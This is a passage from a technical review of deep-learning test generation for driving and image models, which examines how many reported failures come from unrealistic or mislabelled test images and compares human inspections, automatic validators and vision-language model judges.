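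The 42% from the digit study cannot be used to correct the 820 failures that DeepTest reported from its guided search. DeepTest combines ordinary photo edits and cannot paint arbitrary patterns, which may make its images more realistic than DeepConcolic's, but its edits can make the steering label wrong. Finding DeepTest's own rate would require inspecting the 1,339 images that the guided search produced.

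### Coverage-guided testing since 2025

Researchers have continued to develop coverage-guided testing. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and identified the field's underlying assumption that higher coverage makes a test more likely to find errors. They list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

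A recent tool, *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), shows that validity is still difficult to control. It starts from images that a classifier gets right and applies changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. If an altered image raises coverage, the tool puts it back in the queue, so alterations can accumulate as they do in DeepTest. If the classifier gets an altered image wrong, the tool reports a "corner case". Many earlier tools discarded images whose pixels had changed by more than a fixed amount. Vekariya and colleagues drop this limit because it can also exclude realistic changes in weather and lighting. Their reason is sensible, but dropping the limit removes a safeguard against extreme alterations.

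The paper reports 1,539,109 corner cases across four data sets. The published images come with an assessment of their validity, but the paper does not give the share that is invalid. Instead, it argues that the corner cases are useful because retraining the classifiers raised average accuracy from 3% to 80% on corner cases held out from training. But all the searches drew on the same pool of seed images, so the improvement, like the one from DeepTest's retraining on synthetic fog, does not show that the images are realistic.

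One of the four data sets consists of German traffic signs and produced 190,984 corner cases. Lu and colleagues found that synthetic fog and snow often hid traffic lights even from people, so a tester should check that the signs are still readable before counting these corner cases as faults.

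## What people found when they inspected the failures

Dola's team counted 42% of the digit images as invalid because a program rejected them. Other researchers have asked people to judge test images and the failures they cause, but almost none of these researchers looked at what DeepTest and DeepRoad originally reported.

Tian and colleagues, who built DeepTest, rejected about 2% of its reports in the only known inspection of either tool's original failures. Zhang and colleagues compared some of DeepRoad's images with real ones by eye, but this was not a check of its failures. The other evidence comes from different tools, so its rates cannot be used to correct the two published counts. It does show what kinds of mistakes test generators make and how much the results depend on how researchers inspect the failures.

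### Drivers who rated a model's predictions

Deng and colleagues asked drivers to judge a driving model's output. Their tool, RMT, made 3,846 test images from 942 road images using seven if-then rules. They tested Epoch on these images, along with VGG16 and ResNet101, two image-recognition networks they had adapted to predict steering angle or speed.

For the human study, the team drew 345 image pairs at random, each with VGG16's predictions. Sixty-four paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated, on separate scales from 1 to 7, how real the transformed image looked and, based on their own driving experience, how reasonable the new prediction was. The team planned on eight raters per pair and later removed three workers with less than a year of driving experience. The raters did not know which predictions violated a rule.

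| Change to the image | Expected response | VGG16's violation rate | Mean realism rating | Typical rating, prediction obeys the rule | Typical rating, prediction violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian | Slow down | 9% | About 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Add a speed-limit sign | Slow down | 9% | About 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Remove lane lines | Same steering | 16% | Above 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Replace buildings with trees | Same steering | 42% | About 4.7 | 5 | 4 |
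| Turn day into night | Slow down | 29% | Above 5 | 6 | 5 |

The typical ratings are medians, except that the 4 and the 5 in the last column are averages.

Deng and colleagues explain that a high rating for a violating prediction means the rater disagrees with RMT. For three of the five changes, the typical rating for these predictions was 6, so drivers mostly found the reported failures reasonable. Deng and colleagues still conclude that raters saw the violations as likely errors. The ratings support this only for the trees and the night scenes, where violating predictions scored lower than obeying ones.

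The ratings do not show that the other violations were false, either, because few of them were in the sample. Violations made up 5.36% of the pedestrian pairs, which fits three pairs in 56 or six in 112. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and plan to correct it in later work.

Raters also gave almost everything a 5 or 6, so they may have been reluctant to call any prediction unreasonable. They earned $0.50 for a set of 23 pairs that took about 15 minutes, or about 39 seconds for both judgements on each pair. Their agreement averaged 0.48 for realism and 0.37 for reasonableness on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deng and colleagues call this fairly consistent because it is above zero, but researchers who use the measure often want at least 0.67, even for tentative conclusions.

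This group is still studying the question. One of the four research questions in *AutoMT*, which some of the same researchers built, is whether the violations it detects match what people see as unsafe.

### Any slowdown or a 30% slowdown

RMT's pedestrian test has two versions that use the same 532 image pairs. The model passes the first if its predicted speed falls at all, and the second if the speed falls by at least 30%. Deng and colleagues also tried other thresholds.

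| Slowdown needed to pass | Epoch's violations | VGG16's violations | ResNet101's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 97% | 89% | 89% |
| 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 97% |

(The paper's table of thresholds gives 86.47% for VGG16 in the first row. This looks like a misprint, since the count elsewhere is 46 violations in 532 pairs, or 8.65%.)

Requiring a slowdown of at least 30%, rather than any slowdown, raised the violation rates from 9–55% to 96–98%, with no change to the models or the images. Most of the rise came from the change from any slowdown to 10%. VGG16 predicted a lower speed on 486 of the 532 pairs, but the drop reached 10% on only 60 of them and 30% on 23.

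Neither version is a good test. If a model ignored the pedestrian and its predicted speed went slightly up or down at random, it would pass the lenient version about half the time. Epoch's 55% violation rate is close to what such a model would get. The strict version fails a model that slows from 50 to 40 km/h for a pedestrian standing on the pavement, even though many drivers would consider that careful.

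The human ratings are also evidence about the strict rule. Violations were only about 5% of the pedestrian sample, so the team must have sorted those pairs by the lenient rule. Of the 486 predictions that obey the lenient rule, 463 (95%) violate the strict one. If the sample was typical, most of the obeying predictions that drivers rated, with a median of 6, count as failures under the strict rule. Even if the raters were generous, this suggests that many of the 509 failures reported for VGG16 under the 30% rule are false.

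In steering tests, the violation rate also depends on the chosen tolerance. When RMT replaced buildings with trees, VGG16's violation rate was 42% at the standard tolerance of 1.39° and 5% at the loosest tolerance in the paper.

### How real the images looked

In RMT, harder edits received lower realism ratings. Raters gave about 6 to images with a pasted pedestrian or sign, where most of the original photograph was untouched. They gave the lowest mean rating, 4.7, to images in which a generative network had redrawn the scene to replace buildings with trees.

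The ratings of the night scenes are the closest thing to a human evaluation of DeepRoad's method, because RMT generated those scenes with UNIT, the same image-translation network that DeepRoad uses for rain and snow. Their mean rating was above 5, on the realistic side of neutral. But RMT used a version of UNIT trained on a large driving dataset, while DeepRoad's version was trained to produce rain from a single YouTube video. Night scenes also don't require the network to draw raindrops or snowflakes.

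Deng and colleagues also re-created both tools' rain because they could not find the original code or trained networks. For DeepTest, they used public code that draws rain with OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. For DeepRoad, they trained the same network design on their own dataset, A2D2. They added a third kind of rain from a newer network, UGATIT. They then counted how often each model's steering changed by more than the tolerance on 942 images.

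| Rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created DeepTest | 2 | 501 | 0 |
| Re-created DeepRoad | 11 | 541 | 1 |
| UGATIT | 20 | 546 | 2 |

The model matters far more here than the kind of rain. VGG16 fails on more than half of the images with each of the three kinds of rain, while the other two models hardly ever fail. The drawn rain produced the fewest failures, though it should have produced the most if crude rain caused most of them. Deng and colleagues take the higher counts as a sign that RMT is more effective, but establishing that requires checking the failures. The 345 rated pairs included none of these rainy images, so the experiment provides no human judgement of either tool's rain.

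Woodlief and colleagues checked the failures they found for realism. They tested five programs that label every pixel of a road image, for example as road, car or person. A self-driving car may rely on such a program to interpret what its cameras record, though the program does not steer. The team's tool pastes a car or a person from one photograph into another, or recolours a car. It also edits the correct labels to match, so the main remaining doubt is whether a camera could have recorded the edited image.

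The team took 3,475 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, and removed 42 because the best program already did poorly on them. From the rest, the tool made 150,000 test images, 50,000 with each kind of change. The team then ran all five programs on every test image and compared the percentage of pixels each program labelled correctly with its percentage on the seed image. A drop of at least one percentage point counted as an inconsistency. The team found 1,210 inconsistencies, from 884 test images. Pasted cars caused 877, pasted people 280 and new colours 53.

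The three authors then examined every image that caused a drop of five points or more, and a tenth of the images that caused a smaller drop. The table gives the share they classed as false positives because the image was unrealistic.

| Program | Drop of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | None found |
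| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | None found |

The rejected images show how hard it is to paste one object convincingly. In some, a car is far too small for its place on the road or covers a person walking a dog. In others, a car with bright reflections stands under a cloudy sky. The tool checks perspective, position and brightness before it pastes an object, but it didn't catch these errors.

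For four of the five programs, the false positive rate was higher among drops of 5 to 10 points than among smaller ones, probably because badly pasted objects confuse a program more than well pasted ones do. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers can use the size of the drop to decide which failures to look at first. By their figures, a developer who did this would often start where false reports are most common. This would waste little time, since they estimate that rejecting an unrealistic image takes a few seconds, but anyone who cites only the most dramatic failures will probably include many false ones.

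The percentages for the largest drops are based on little data, because only 20 drops exceeded ten points and those were spread across three programs. SDCNet's 0% could come from one or two images.

*AutoMT* argues that its images keep the important content of a scene despite imperfect realism, so a model that fails to slow down for an added pedestrian is still a safety concern. This argument is persuasive when the flaw is a missing shadow, but weaker when the pedestrian is half the proper size or overlaps a parked car, because the model may miss a figure that it would recognise on a real street.

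A failure on a realistic input may also not matter. In one of Woodlief and colleagues' examples, a person added to the image partly hides a bus, and EfficientPS labels the bus as a train. The label is wrong, but a car would probably behave the same way behind a bus or a train.

### Failures in which the correct answer had changed

Studies of image classifiers give the clearest figures on wrong labels, because people can say what an image shows. Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which produces a new image. DeepJanus stores a digit as a line drawing and bends the lines.

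The researchers collected 1,080 misclassified images, 100 per tool for each set of digits and 20 per tool for ImageNet, which DeepJanus could not handle. Every digit was supposed to be a 5 and every ImageNet photograph a pizza. The researchers hired 220 people, and two of them looked at each image and chose what it showed from a list that included "none of these". An image was valid if both people chose some class and invalid if both chose "none of these". The researchers dropped images that only one of the two people assigned to a class.

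Each cell in the next table shows the share of images that were valid, followed by the share of those valid images that people still saw as a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
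| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not run |

A valid input can still cause a false failure report if its correct label has changed. People could read 90% of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9% of the readable ones were still a 5, so only about 8% of the reported misclassifications were real mistakes on a readable 5. In one of the others, people saw a clear 1, and the tool would have reported a failure even if the classifier had correctly answered "1".

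The search predictably produces false failures because the generator looks for an image that the classifier does not call a 5, and it can succeed by drawing a different digit. The same thing happens in a steering test when the tool moves the road but keeps the old expected steering angle. Across the five tools, only about a third of the house-number failures had both a readable image and a correct label.

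Newer generators have the same problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative network: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (which, like UNIT, use a discriminator) and diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. All three were tested with the same search, which makes small random changes to the numbers that control the image, keeps the versions that bring the classifier closest to a mistake, and repeats until the classifier fails or 250 rounds have passed. The study covered MNIST, SVHN, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

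The human check involved 364 participants, again with two per image. Added up over all the experiments, the results are as follows.

| Images | Misclassified | Valid according to both people | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 338 | 203 | 103 (30%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 379 | 132 | 54 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 351 | 173 | 84 (24%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 371 | 320 | 149 (40%) |
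| ImageNet pizzas | 380 | 349 | 244 (64%) |
| Total | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 (35%) |

So people confirmed only about one in three of the reported misclassifications. Diffusion models did best on photographs, where people accepted nearly all of the misclassified pizza images as valid, and about 90% of those still showed pizza. On MNIST, diffusion models did worst of the three generators, and fewer than half of their images were valid. Maryam and colleagues suggest that simple, low-resolution images don't have enough complexity for the diffusion process to exploit fully.

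Larger changes produced failures faster, but the researchers found no clear sign that these changes made images less valid. They attribute this to a limit in the search, which keeps the numbers controlling the generator within the range used in its training.

All of these rates describe images that made a model fail, and such images are invalid more often than a tool's output as a whole. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for a tool that has a language model rewrite an image's caption and a diffusion model redraw the image to match. People judged that 99.7% of 300 altered ImageNet photographs kept their original label, but that only 82.7% of the images the classifier got wrong were valid. The share they rejected is over 50 times as high among the failures, though they may not have answered exactly the same question about each group. A tester who finds almost no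 invalid images in a random sample of a tool's output therefore cannot assume the same of the failures.

### People and automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella also ran two validators on their images, the autoencoder from Dola's team and SelfOracle. Both reject images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The researchers report that the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time, which they call a good match.

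That figure overstates how well the validators work, because people accepted most of the images. The two raters agreed on 914 images and called 819 of them valid. A program that accepted every image would have matched the raters 90% of the time, more often than either validator did.

| Validator | Invalid images it rejected (of 95) | Valid images it rejected (of 819) | Overall match with people |
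|---|---|---|---|
| Dola's autoencoder | 40 | 216 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 29 | 107 | 81% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The match rates in this table pool all the images, while the published 78% is an average across tools and datasets. People had accepted 84% of the images that Dola's autoencoder rejected.

The digits explain much of this. People accepted all 99 DLFuzz digits on which they agreed, while the autoencoder rejected 59. The pixel changes leave faint grey marks on the black background, which people ignore but which affect the autoencoder's result. This is direct evidence that Dola's 42% includes many readable digits, at least for tools that change pixels.

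The validators made the opposite mistake on ImageNet. They accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that both people rejected. Riccio and Tonella describe one of the four as a patchwork of unrelated parts. Its textures resembled those in the training photographs, so the autoencoders could reconstruct it, but a person could not recognize anything in it.

### How many reviewers it takes to reject an image

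Woodlief and colleagues counted an image as a false positive if any of the three authors rejected it. They call this rule conservative because it keeps them from overstating how many real failures their tool finds. It also raises the estimate of how many failures are false.

Suppose each of three reviewers rejects 20% of the images, and their decisions are independent. At least one reviewer then rejects 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the images. At least two reject 10%, and all three reject 0.8%. If the reviewers always agreed, every voting rule would reject 20%. The voting rule therefore matters most when the images are hard to judge, as these were.

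If we again assume that the authors voted independently, the 43% for EfficientPS's smaller drops would mean that each author rejected about 17% of the images. The 75% for DecoupleSegNet would mean that each rejected about 37%, and a majority vote would have rejected 31%. The paper does not report the individual votes, so the true majority figures are unknown.

Tian and colleagues seem to have used nearly the opposite rule for DeepTest, counting a report as a false positive only when all the authors agreed. If they voted separately, one lenient author was enough to keep a report in the count of real failures. If they discussed each case together, that does not follow. In either case, the gap between DeepTest's 2% and the 11% to 75% in four of Woodlief and colleagues' programs is not good evidence that the tools differ in quality.

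The effect is easy to see in Riccio and Tonella's data, since they report how often their two raters disagreed.

| Rule for split votes | Invalid, all 1,080 images | Invalid, 500 house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if either person rejects | 24% | 41% |
| Drop the image | 10% | 19% |
| Reject only if both people reject | 9% | 14% |

For house numbers, the strictest rule gives almost three times the rate of the most lenient one from the same answers. Dropping the split votes removes the doubtful images, the ones a tester most needs to decide about, so it is not as neutral as it looks.

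A published rate may not show how split votes were counted. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disagreements, but they calculate their percentages from all the misclassified images, so a split vote counts against validity. By that measure, 35% of their images were not valid, compared with 24% of Riccio and Tonella's. Dropping the split votes lowers Riccio and Tonella's figure to 10%.

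### The wording of the question

Riccio and Tonella asked people what an image showed, not whether it looked real. DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines, and people accepted 61% of them because they could read the digit. They might have rejected nearly all of them if asked whether a camera could have taken the picture on a street, which is the more relevant question for a steering test.

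The list of answers offered to raters also matters. Riccio and Tonella gave raters four options for each ImageNet picture: pizza, the classifier's answer, some other object, or no object. Maryam and colleagues offered the expected answer and eight common wrong ones. Both studies used the image generator BigGAN to make pizza images. In the first study, raters called every valid image made with Feature Perturbations a pizza. In the second, they did so for only about half. The two tools steer BigGAN differently, which may also explain the gap, but a longer list gives raters more alternatives when they doubt that an image shows a pizza.

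Reviewers can disagree even about whether a camera could have recorded an image. When Woodlief and colleagues' tool turned a red car blue, it also turned the brake lights blue. They point out that such a car is physically possible, though regulations make it implausible. Whether a reviewer accepts the image therefore depends on whether they ask what could exist or what a driver might meet. Missing shadows are a bigger problem. The tool never draws a shadow for a pasted object, so a strict reviewer could reject nearly every car pasted into a sunny street.

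When people rate images on a scale instead of answering yes or no, the reader has to decide which ratings count as unreal. Deng and colleagues publish means and medians, which do not show what share of the images raters considered unreal. Calculating that share would require the individual ratings and a cut-off, such as counting any rating below 4 as unreal.

An inspector of steering failures has to check both whether the image is realistic and whether the expected answer is correct. RMT's raters judged both, but the paper reports the two sets of ratings separately. In most of the other studies, inspectors checked only one.

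| What people inspected | What they had to judge | Share they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTest's 6,339 original failures (Tian and colleagues) | Whether the steering was safe | 2% |
| 345 RMT image pairs, most without a violation (Deng and colleagues) | How real the image looked | No share published; mean ratings from 4.7 to about 6 out of 7 |
| The same 345 pairs | How reasonable the prediction was | No share published; typical ratings from 4 to 6 out of 7 for violations |
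| Failures of five pixel-labelling programs (Woodlief and colleagues) | Whether the image could come from the real world | 11% to 43% for small drops, 0% to 75% for larger ones |
| 1,080 misclassified images from five generators (Riccio and Tonella) | What the image showed, if anything | 10% invalid without split votes; about a third of the valid ones had lost their label |
| 1,819 misclassified images from three kinds of generative network (Maryam and colleagues) | What the image showed, if anything | 35% not valid; 65% not valid or without the original label |
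| Altered ImageNet photographs (Baresi and colleagues) | Whether the image kept its label or was valid | 0.3% of altered images; 17.3% of misclassified ones |

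## Automatic checks for invalid test images

People can inspect a few thousand images, but a tool such as FuzzInsight reports more than a million failures, so testers use validators to remove invalid images automatically. Validators can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets an invalid image through, and if the model fails on that image, a false failure report stays in the count. A false rejection removes a valid image, so testers may miss a genuine fault it exposed.

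DeepRoad's validator and the autoencoder that Dola's team used measure only how closely the transformed image resembles the training data, so neither can detect when the steering label is no longer correct. Most newer validators compare the transformed image with its seed image instead.

### Checking that the road has kept its shape

Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to redraw frames from a driving simulator as other places, seasons and times of day. Their validator checks each new image in three steps:

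1. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, marks the road in both images.
2. The program scores how similar the two road areas are, from 0 to 1, with a measure called OC-TSS.
3. It accepts the new image if the score is at least 0.9.

The team chose the threshold by sorting 150 simulator images into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and comparing the scores within and between these groups. They set it high because they thought accepting an image of a different road was worse than rejecting some good images.

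They then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether both images showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The published false positive rate of 3% is the share of all 87 pairs that the validator accepted but were invalid. Of the 51 pairs it accepted, 3 were invalid (6%), and with so few pairs the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. The validator was wrong much more often when it rejected an image, since people saw the same road in 16 of the 36 rejected pairs (44%). The results also leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

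This validator checks whether an image's label is preserved, to the extent that the shape of the road determines the steering. It does not check realism, so an image with a purple sky would pass. In a separate survey, people rated the realism of images that the validator had accepted. They gave the lowest ratings to images made by instruction editing, in which a model redraws the whole frame from a command such as "add trees".

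Instruction editing also produced most of the failures. The team ran four steering models in closed-loop tests and counted how often the car left its lane or hit something. These tests replaced each diffusion model with a faster network that imitated it, but the rejection rates below are for the diffusion models themselves.

| Method | Images rejected | Failures after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | About 48% | 411 |
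| Inpainting (keeps the road and redraws the rest) | Under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting, then refining the whole frame | 12% | 92 |

Of the 600 failures that remained after the validator filtered the images, 69% came from the least realistic images. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may mislead a model even after passing the validator. These images were also the least like the training data, so some of the failures may be genuine faults in unfamiliar conditions. Baresi and colleagues do not report the number of failures without the validator, so we cannot tell how many false reports it removed.

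A score for the whole road can miss a small change that matters. Suppose the score is the area the two roads share divided by the area they cover together, and the road covers 15,360 pixels, or 30% of a 160-by-320-pixel frame. If the diffusion model moves 700 pixels of distant road to the other side of the frame, the score is 14,660/16,060, or 0.91, and the image passes, even though those pixels may be the only sign of the next bend.

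The segmentation network can also fail on the altered image. If fog causes it to mark the road incorrectly, the two road areas no longer match and the validator rejects the image, even if a driver could still see the road. The validator would then tend to remove the most difficult valid images.

The check covers only the kinds of object the tester lists. For city driving, the team required a score of 0.9 for pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road. With these checks in place, the altered images led the InterFuser driving system to run 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, none of which happened with the original images.

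A validator like this would suit DeepTest's shifts and rotations, because it can detect that the road has moved. It would do little to resolve doubts about DeepTest's fog, because it accepts any foggy image in which the network can still detect the road.

### Learning from human labels

Ghobari and colleagues let people define validity by example. Their validator, HiL-TV, calculates 13 measures of how a transformed image differs from its seed image, such as changes in texture, in pixel values and in the objects that a segmentation network finds. It then uses active learning, in which a program asks people to label only the cases it is unsure about:

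1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A classifier learns to predict these labels from the 13 measures.
3. The program accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a chosen level.
4. People label a random batch of the remaining pairs, the classifier trains again, and the program returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

The validator tests different things depending on what the labellers were asked. Ghobari and colleagues used photographs of power-grid equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Labellers rejected images with heavy distortion, unnatural lighting or invented objects, and experts then checked that defects such as a cracked insulator were still visible, so these labels cover both realism and label preservation. A second dataset, of small CIFAR-10 photographs, covers only label preservation, because a pair is valid if people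 gave the same answer, "car" or "not car", for both images.

The next table shows the smallest amount of human labelling that reached each of two accuracy levels. The experiment used existing labels as the human answers, so those answers were always correct and all the errors were on pairs the classifier decided. The last column gives the error rate for those pairs alone.

| Images | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled by people | Errors among the other pairs |
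|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid (6,493 pairs) | 96% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (1,574 pairs) | 96% | 48.8% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the 99% accuracy therefore comes from people labelling four fifths of the pairs. Each row also shows only the best result from 720 configurations, and a tester with new images would not know in advance which to use. Real labellers make mistakes too. The two who labelled the power-grid images disagreed on about 13% of them, and the team left those images out.

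In a separate comparison, HiL-TV accepted an average of 99.5% of the valid pairs across both datasets, and an average of 96.7% of the pairs it accepted were valid. These averages make HiL-TV look better than it is, because 81% of the CIFAR-10 pairs were valid before any filtering. If the same averages held for CIFAR-10 alone, HiL-TV would accept about 14% of the invalid pairs.

A validator trained on one kind of image may not work on another. The best single measure on the power-grid images, which compares high-level features of the two images, had a correlation of 0.78 with validity there but 0.01 on CIFAR-10. A team testing a steering model would need people to label its own road images, judging whether a camera could have recorded each image and whether the original steering angle was still right.

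Biagiola, Tonella and Riccio (2026) also train their validator, DeepNaqqal, on human labels, adapting existing vision networks to predict people's verdicts. They argue that there is a "critical mismatch" between earlier automatic validators' criteria and people's, which is consistent with the errors that Riccio and Tonella measured in two autoencoders.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened generated images without human labels, keeping only those that passed fixed limits on a classifier's confidence and on how far the image had changed. People then checked 25 of the remaining images for each generator setting. They accepted 88% to 100% of the clothing images, but only 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 44% to 80% of the handwritten digits. Similarity to the seed image is weak evidence that the label still applies,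 because a few changed pixels can make a digit unreadable or turn it into another one.

### Limits set by human recognition

A tester can also avoid invalid images by limiting the strength of each transformation. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set these limits by measuring when people stop recognising what an image shows. They defined the visual change between a seed image and its transformed version as

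Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visible information in the seed image survives. Δ is zero if people cannot see the change or if it makes the image clearer.

About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the team tested 1,000 pairs, showing each image to five people. They sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for a first limit, the Δ at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the seed images. The second limit is the Δ at which people begin to give different answers to the seed image and the transformed one.

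| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy falls | ImageNet, answers change | CIFAR-10, accuracy falls | CIFAR-10, answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The right limit depends on the test oracle. The accuracy limit suits DeepTest, which compares predictions with the driver's steering angle, and the limit on changed answers suits DeepRoad, which compares two predictions. For contrast changes to ImageNet photographs, these limits are 0.77 and 0.28 respectively, so a tester who picked the wrong one could accept many invalid images or reject many valid ones.

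Limits of this kind would exclude fog so thick that people cannot see a traffic light, a problem Lu and colleagues found in their synthetic weather. They can also show that a test is too easy. Hu and colleagues compared their limits with ImageNet-C, a standard set of altered photographs. Its brightness changes are stronger than people can tolerate, but its noise, blur and frost stay below the limit, so tests using those three alterations could miss faults that appear at higher strengths people can still handle.

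The limits concern only recognition, and an image can be easy to recognise but still unrealistic. They are also averages, so some images below a limit may be unreadable and some above it may be clear. They depend partly on the size of the experiment, since a larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in accuracy and would tend to set a lower limit.

A team testing a steering network cannot simply reuse these numbers, because the limits differ between datasets and come from a car-recognition task. It could run its own experiment by showing drivers altered road images and asking which way they would steer. Showing each image for only 200 milliseconds might set the limits too low, because drivers usually see the road for longer.

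VIF does not suit shifts and rotations, which move the content of an image without making it harder to see. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, separates outputs that should stay the same from outputs that should change with the image. For example, if a car moves across the frame, a detector should still call it a car but report a new position. Steering is also an output that should change after a shift.

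Ghobari and colleagues tuned a VIF threshold on part of their labelled data, then tested it as a validator. Subtracting their reported gains from HiL-TV's 97% accuracy gives the threshold an average accuracy of about 85%, compared with about 75% for an autoencoder and 67% for a program that accepts everything.

Hu and colleagues report accuracy instead of a number of failures, so they give no failure counts to compare before and after the limits. Within the limits, none of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirement to do as well on transformed images as on the originals, at 95% confidence. Some of the gaps in accuracy were small. For example, adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a common classifier, from 99.5% to 99.1%.

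### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words, so a tester can ask it whether a transformed image is valid. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how well this works, although its tool tests other vision-language models and does not involve driving. The tool alters a picture, a question about it, or both, and looks for wrong answers. In one example, it changes the shading of some doughnuts and rewords a question about their colour.

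The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the original picture and question with the known answer, followed by the altered version. It first checks whether the known answer still holds, without access to the tested model's output. A separate call then checks whether that output is wrong. This avoids the weakness of DeepTest's filter, which relied on the tested model's own errors.

| Judge's verdict | Reported failures | Share |
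|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| The correct answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Invalid input, or no verdict | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| The model's answer was correct | 2,053 | 1.4% |

Graduate students then checked samples without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with about 92% of the sampled confirmed failures, averaged over the three tasks, so roughly 9,600 of the 121,235 confirmed failures are probably false. They also agreed with 85% to 95% of the sampled rejections. If those samples were typical, the judge discarded between 1,400 and 4,100 genuine failures and rejected about 70% of the false ones.

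Before any of these tests, simpler filters had removed 70% to 77% of the altered inputs whose correct answer had changed, but also 9% to 16% of those whose correct answer had not. In an experiment on three of the models, the judge confirmed 82% of failures with the filters on and 72% with them off.

The judge here mainly checked whether the original label still applied. It could reject a meaningless input, but it did not have to determine whether a camera could have recorded the picture. Steering is also harder to judge. A vision-language model may be able to tell that a bend now goes left instead of right, but detecting a 3° change in the correct steering angle requires the kind of geometry that Pomerleau used.

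Studies of other tasks suggest that the choice of judge and the wording of the question both affect how well a judge agrees with people. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 2,400 generated images and found agreement ranging from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.81. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge matched people on 95% of pass-or-fail checks of generated images. On 117 questions that required evidence from the image, it matched them 68% of the time when asked directly and 91% when it had to ground its answer in that evidence.

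Several judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models judged which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.55), but the best model reached only 0.30 with the majority of people. People rated the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of the models did so in only 5. The automatic method agreed more closely with people, at 0.65, when it only had to detect whether a value was present. For road images, specific yes-or-no questions may therefore work better than asking for a realism rating.

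Text supplied with an image can also mislead a judge. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested vision-language models as quality checks for medical scans. Some models correctly found a defect, then withdrew the finding when they received metadata that contradicted it. A model judging driving images could make a similar mistake if the tester told it that an image showed "light rain" when the road was not visible.

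Some driving tools already use automated judgements of this kind. *AutoMT* treats a test as invalid if it fails any of three yes-or-no checks. Wu and Lu (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, had language models judge the realism of driving scenarios from written descriptions, and found that some models were more robust than others to changes in the scenario. Neither example gives an error rate for judging altered camera images.

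### The cost of each error

A stricter validator leaves fewer false failure reports but discards more genuine ones. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 failures, 400 of them false. At the error rates Baresi and colleagues measured (3 of 23 invalid images accepted and 16 of 64 valid ones rejected), a validator would leave about 52 false reports and 450 genuine ones. This would cut the false share from 40% to about 10%, but it would also discard 150 genuine failures.

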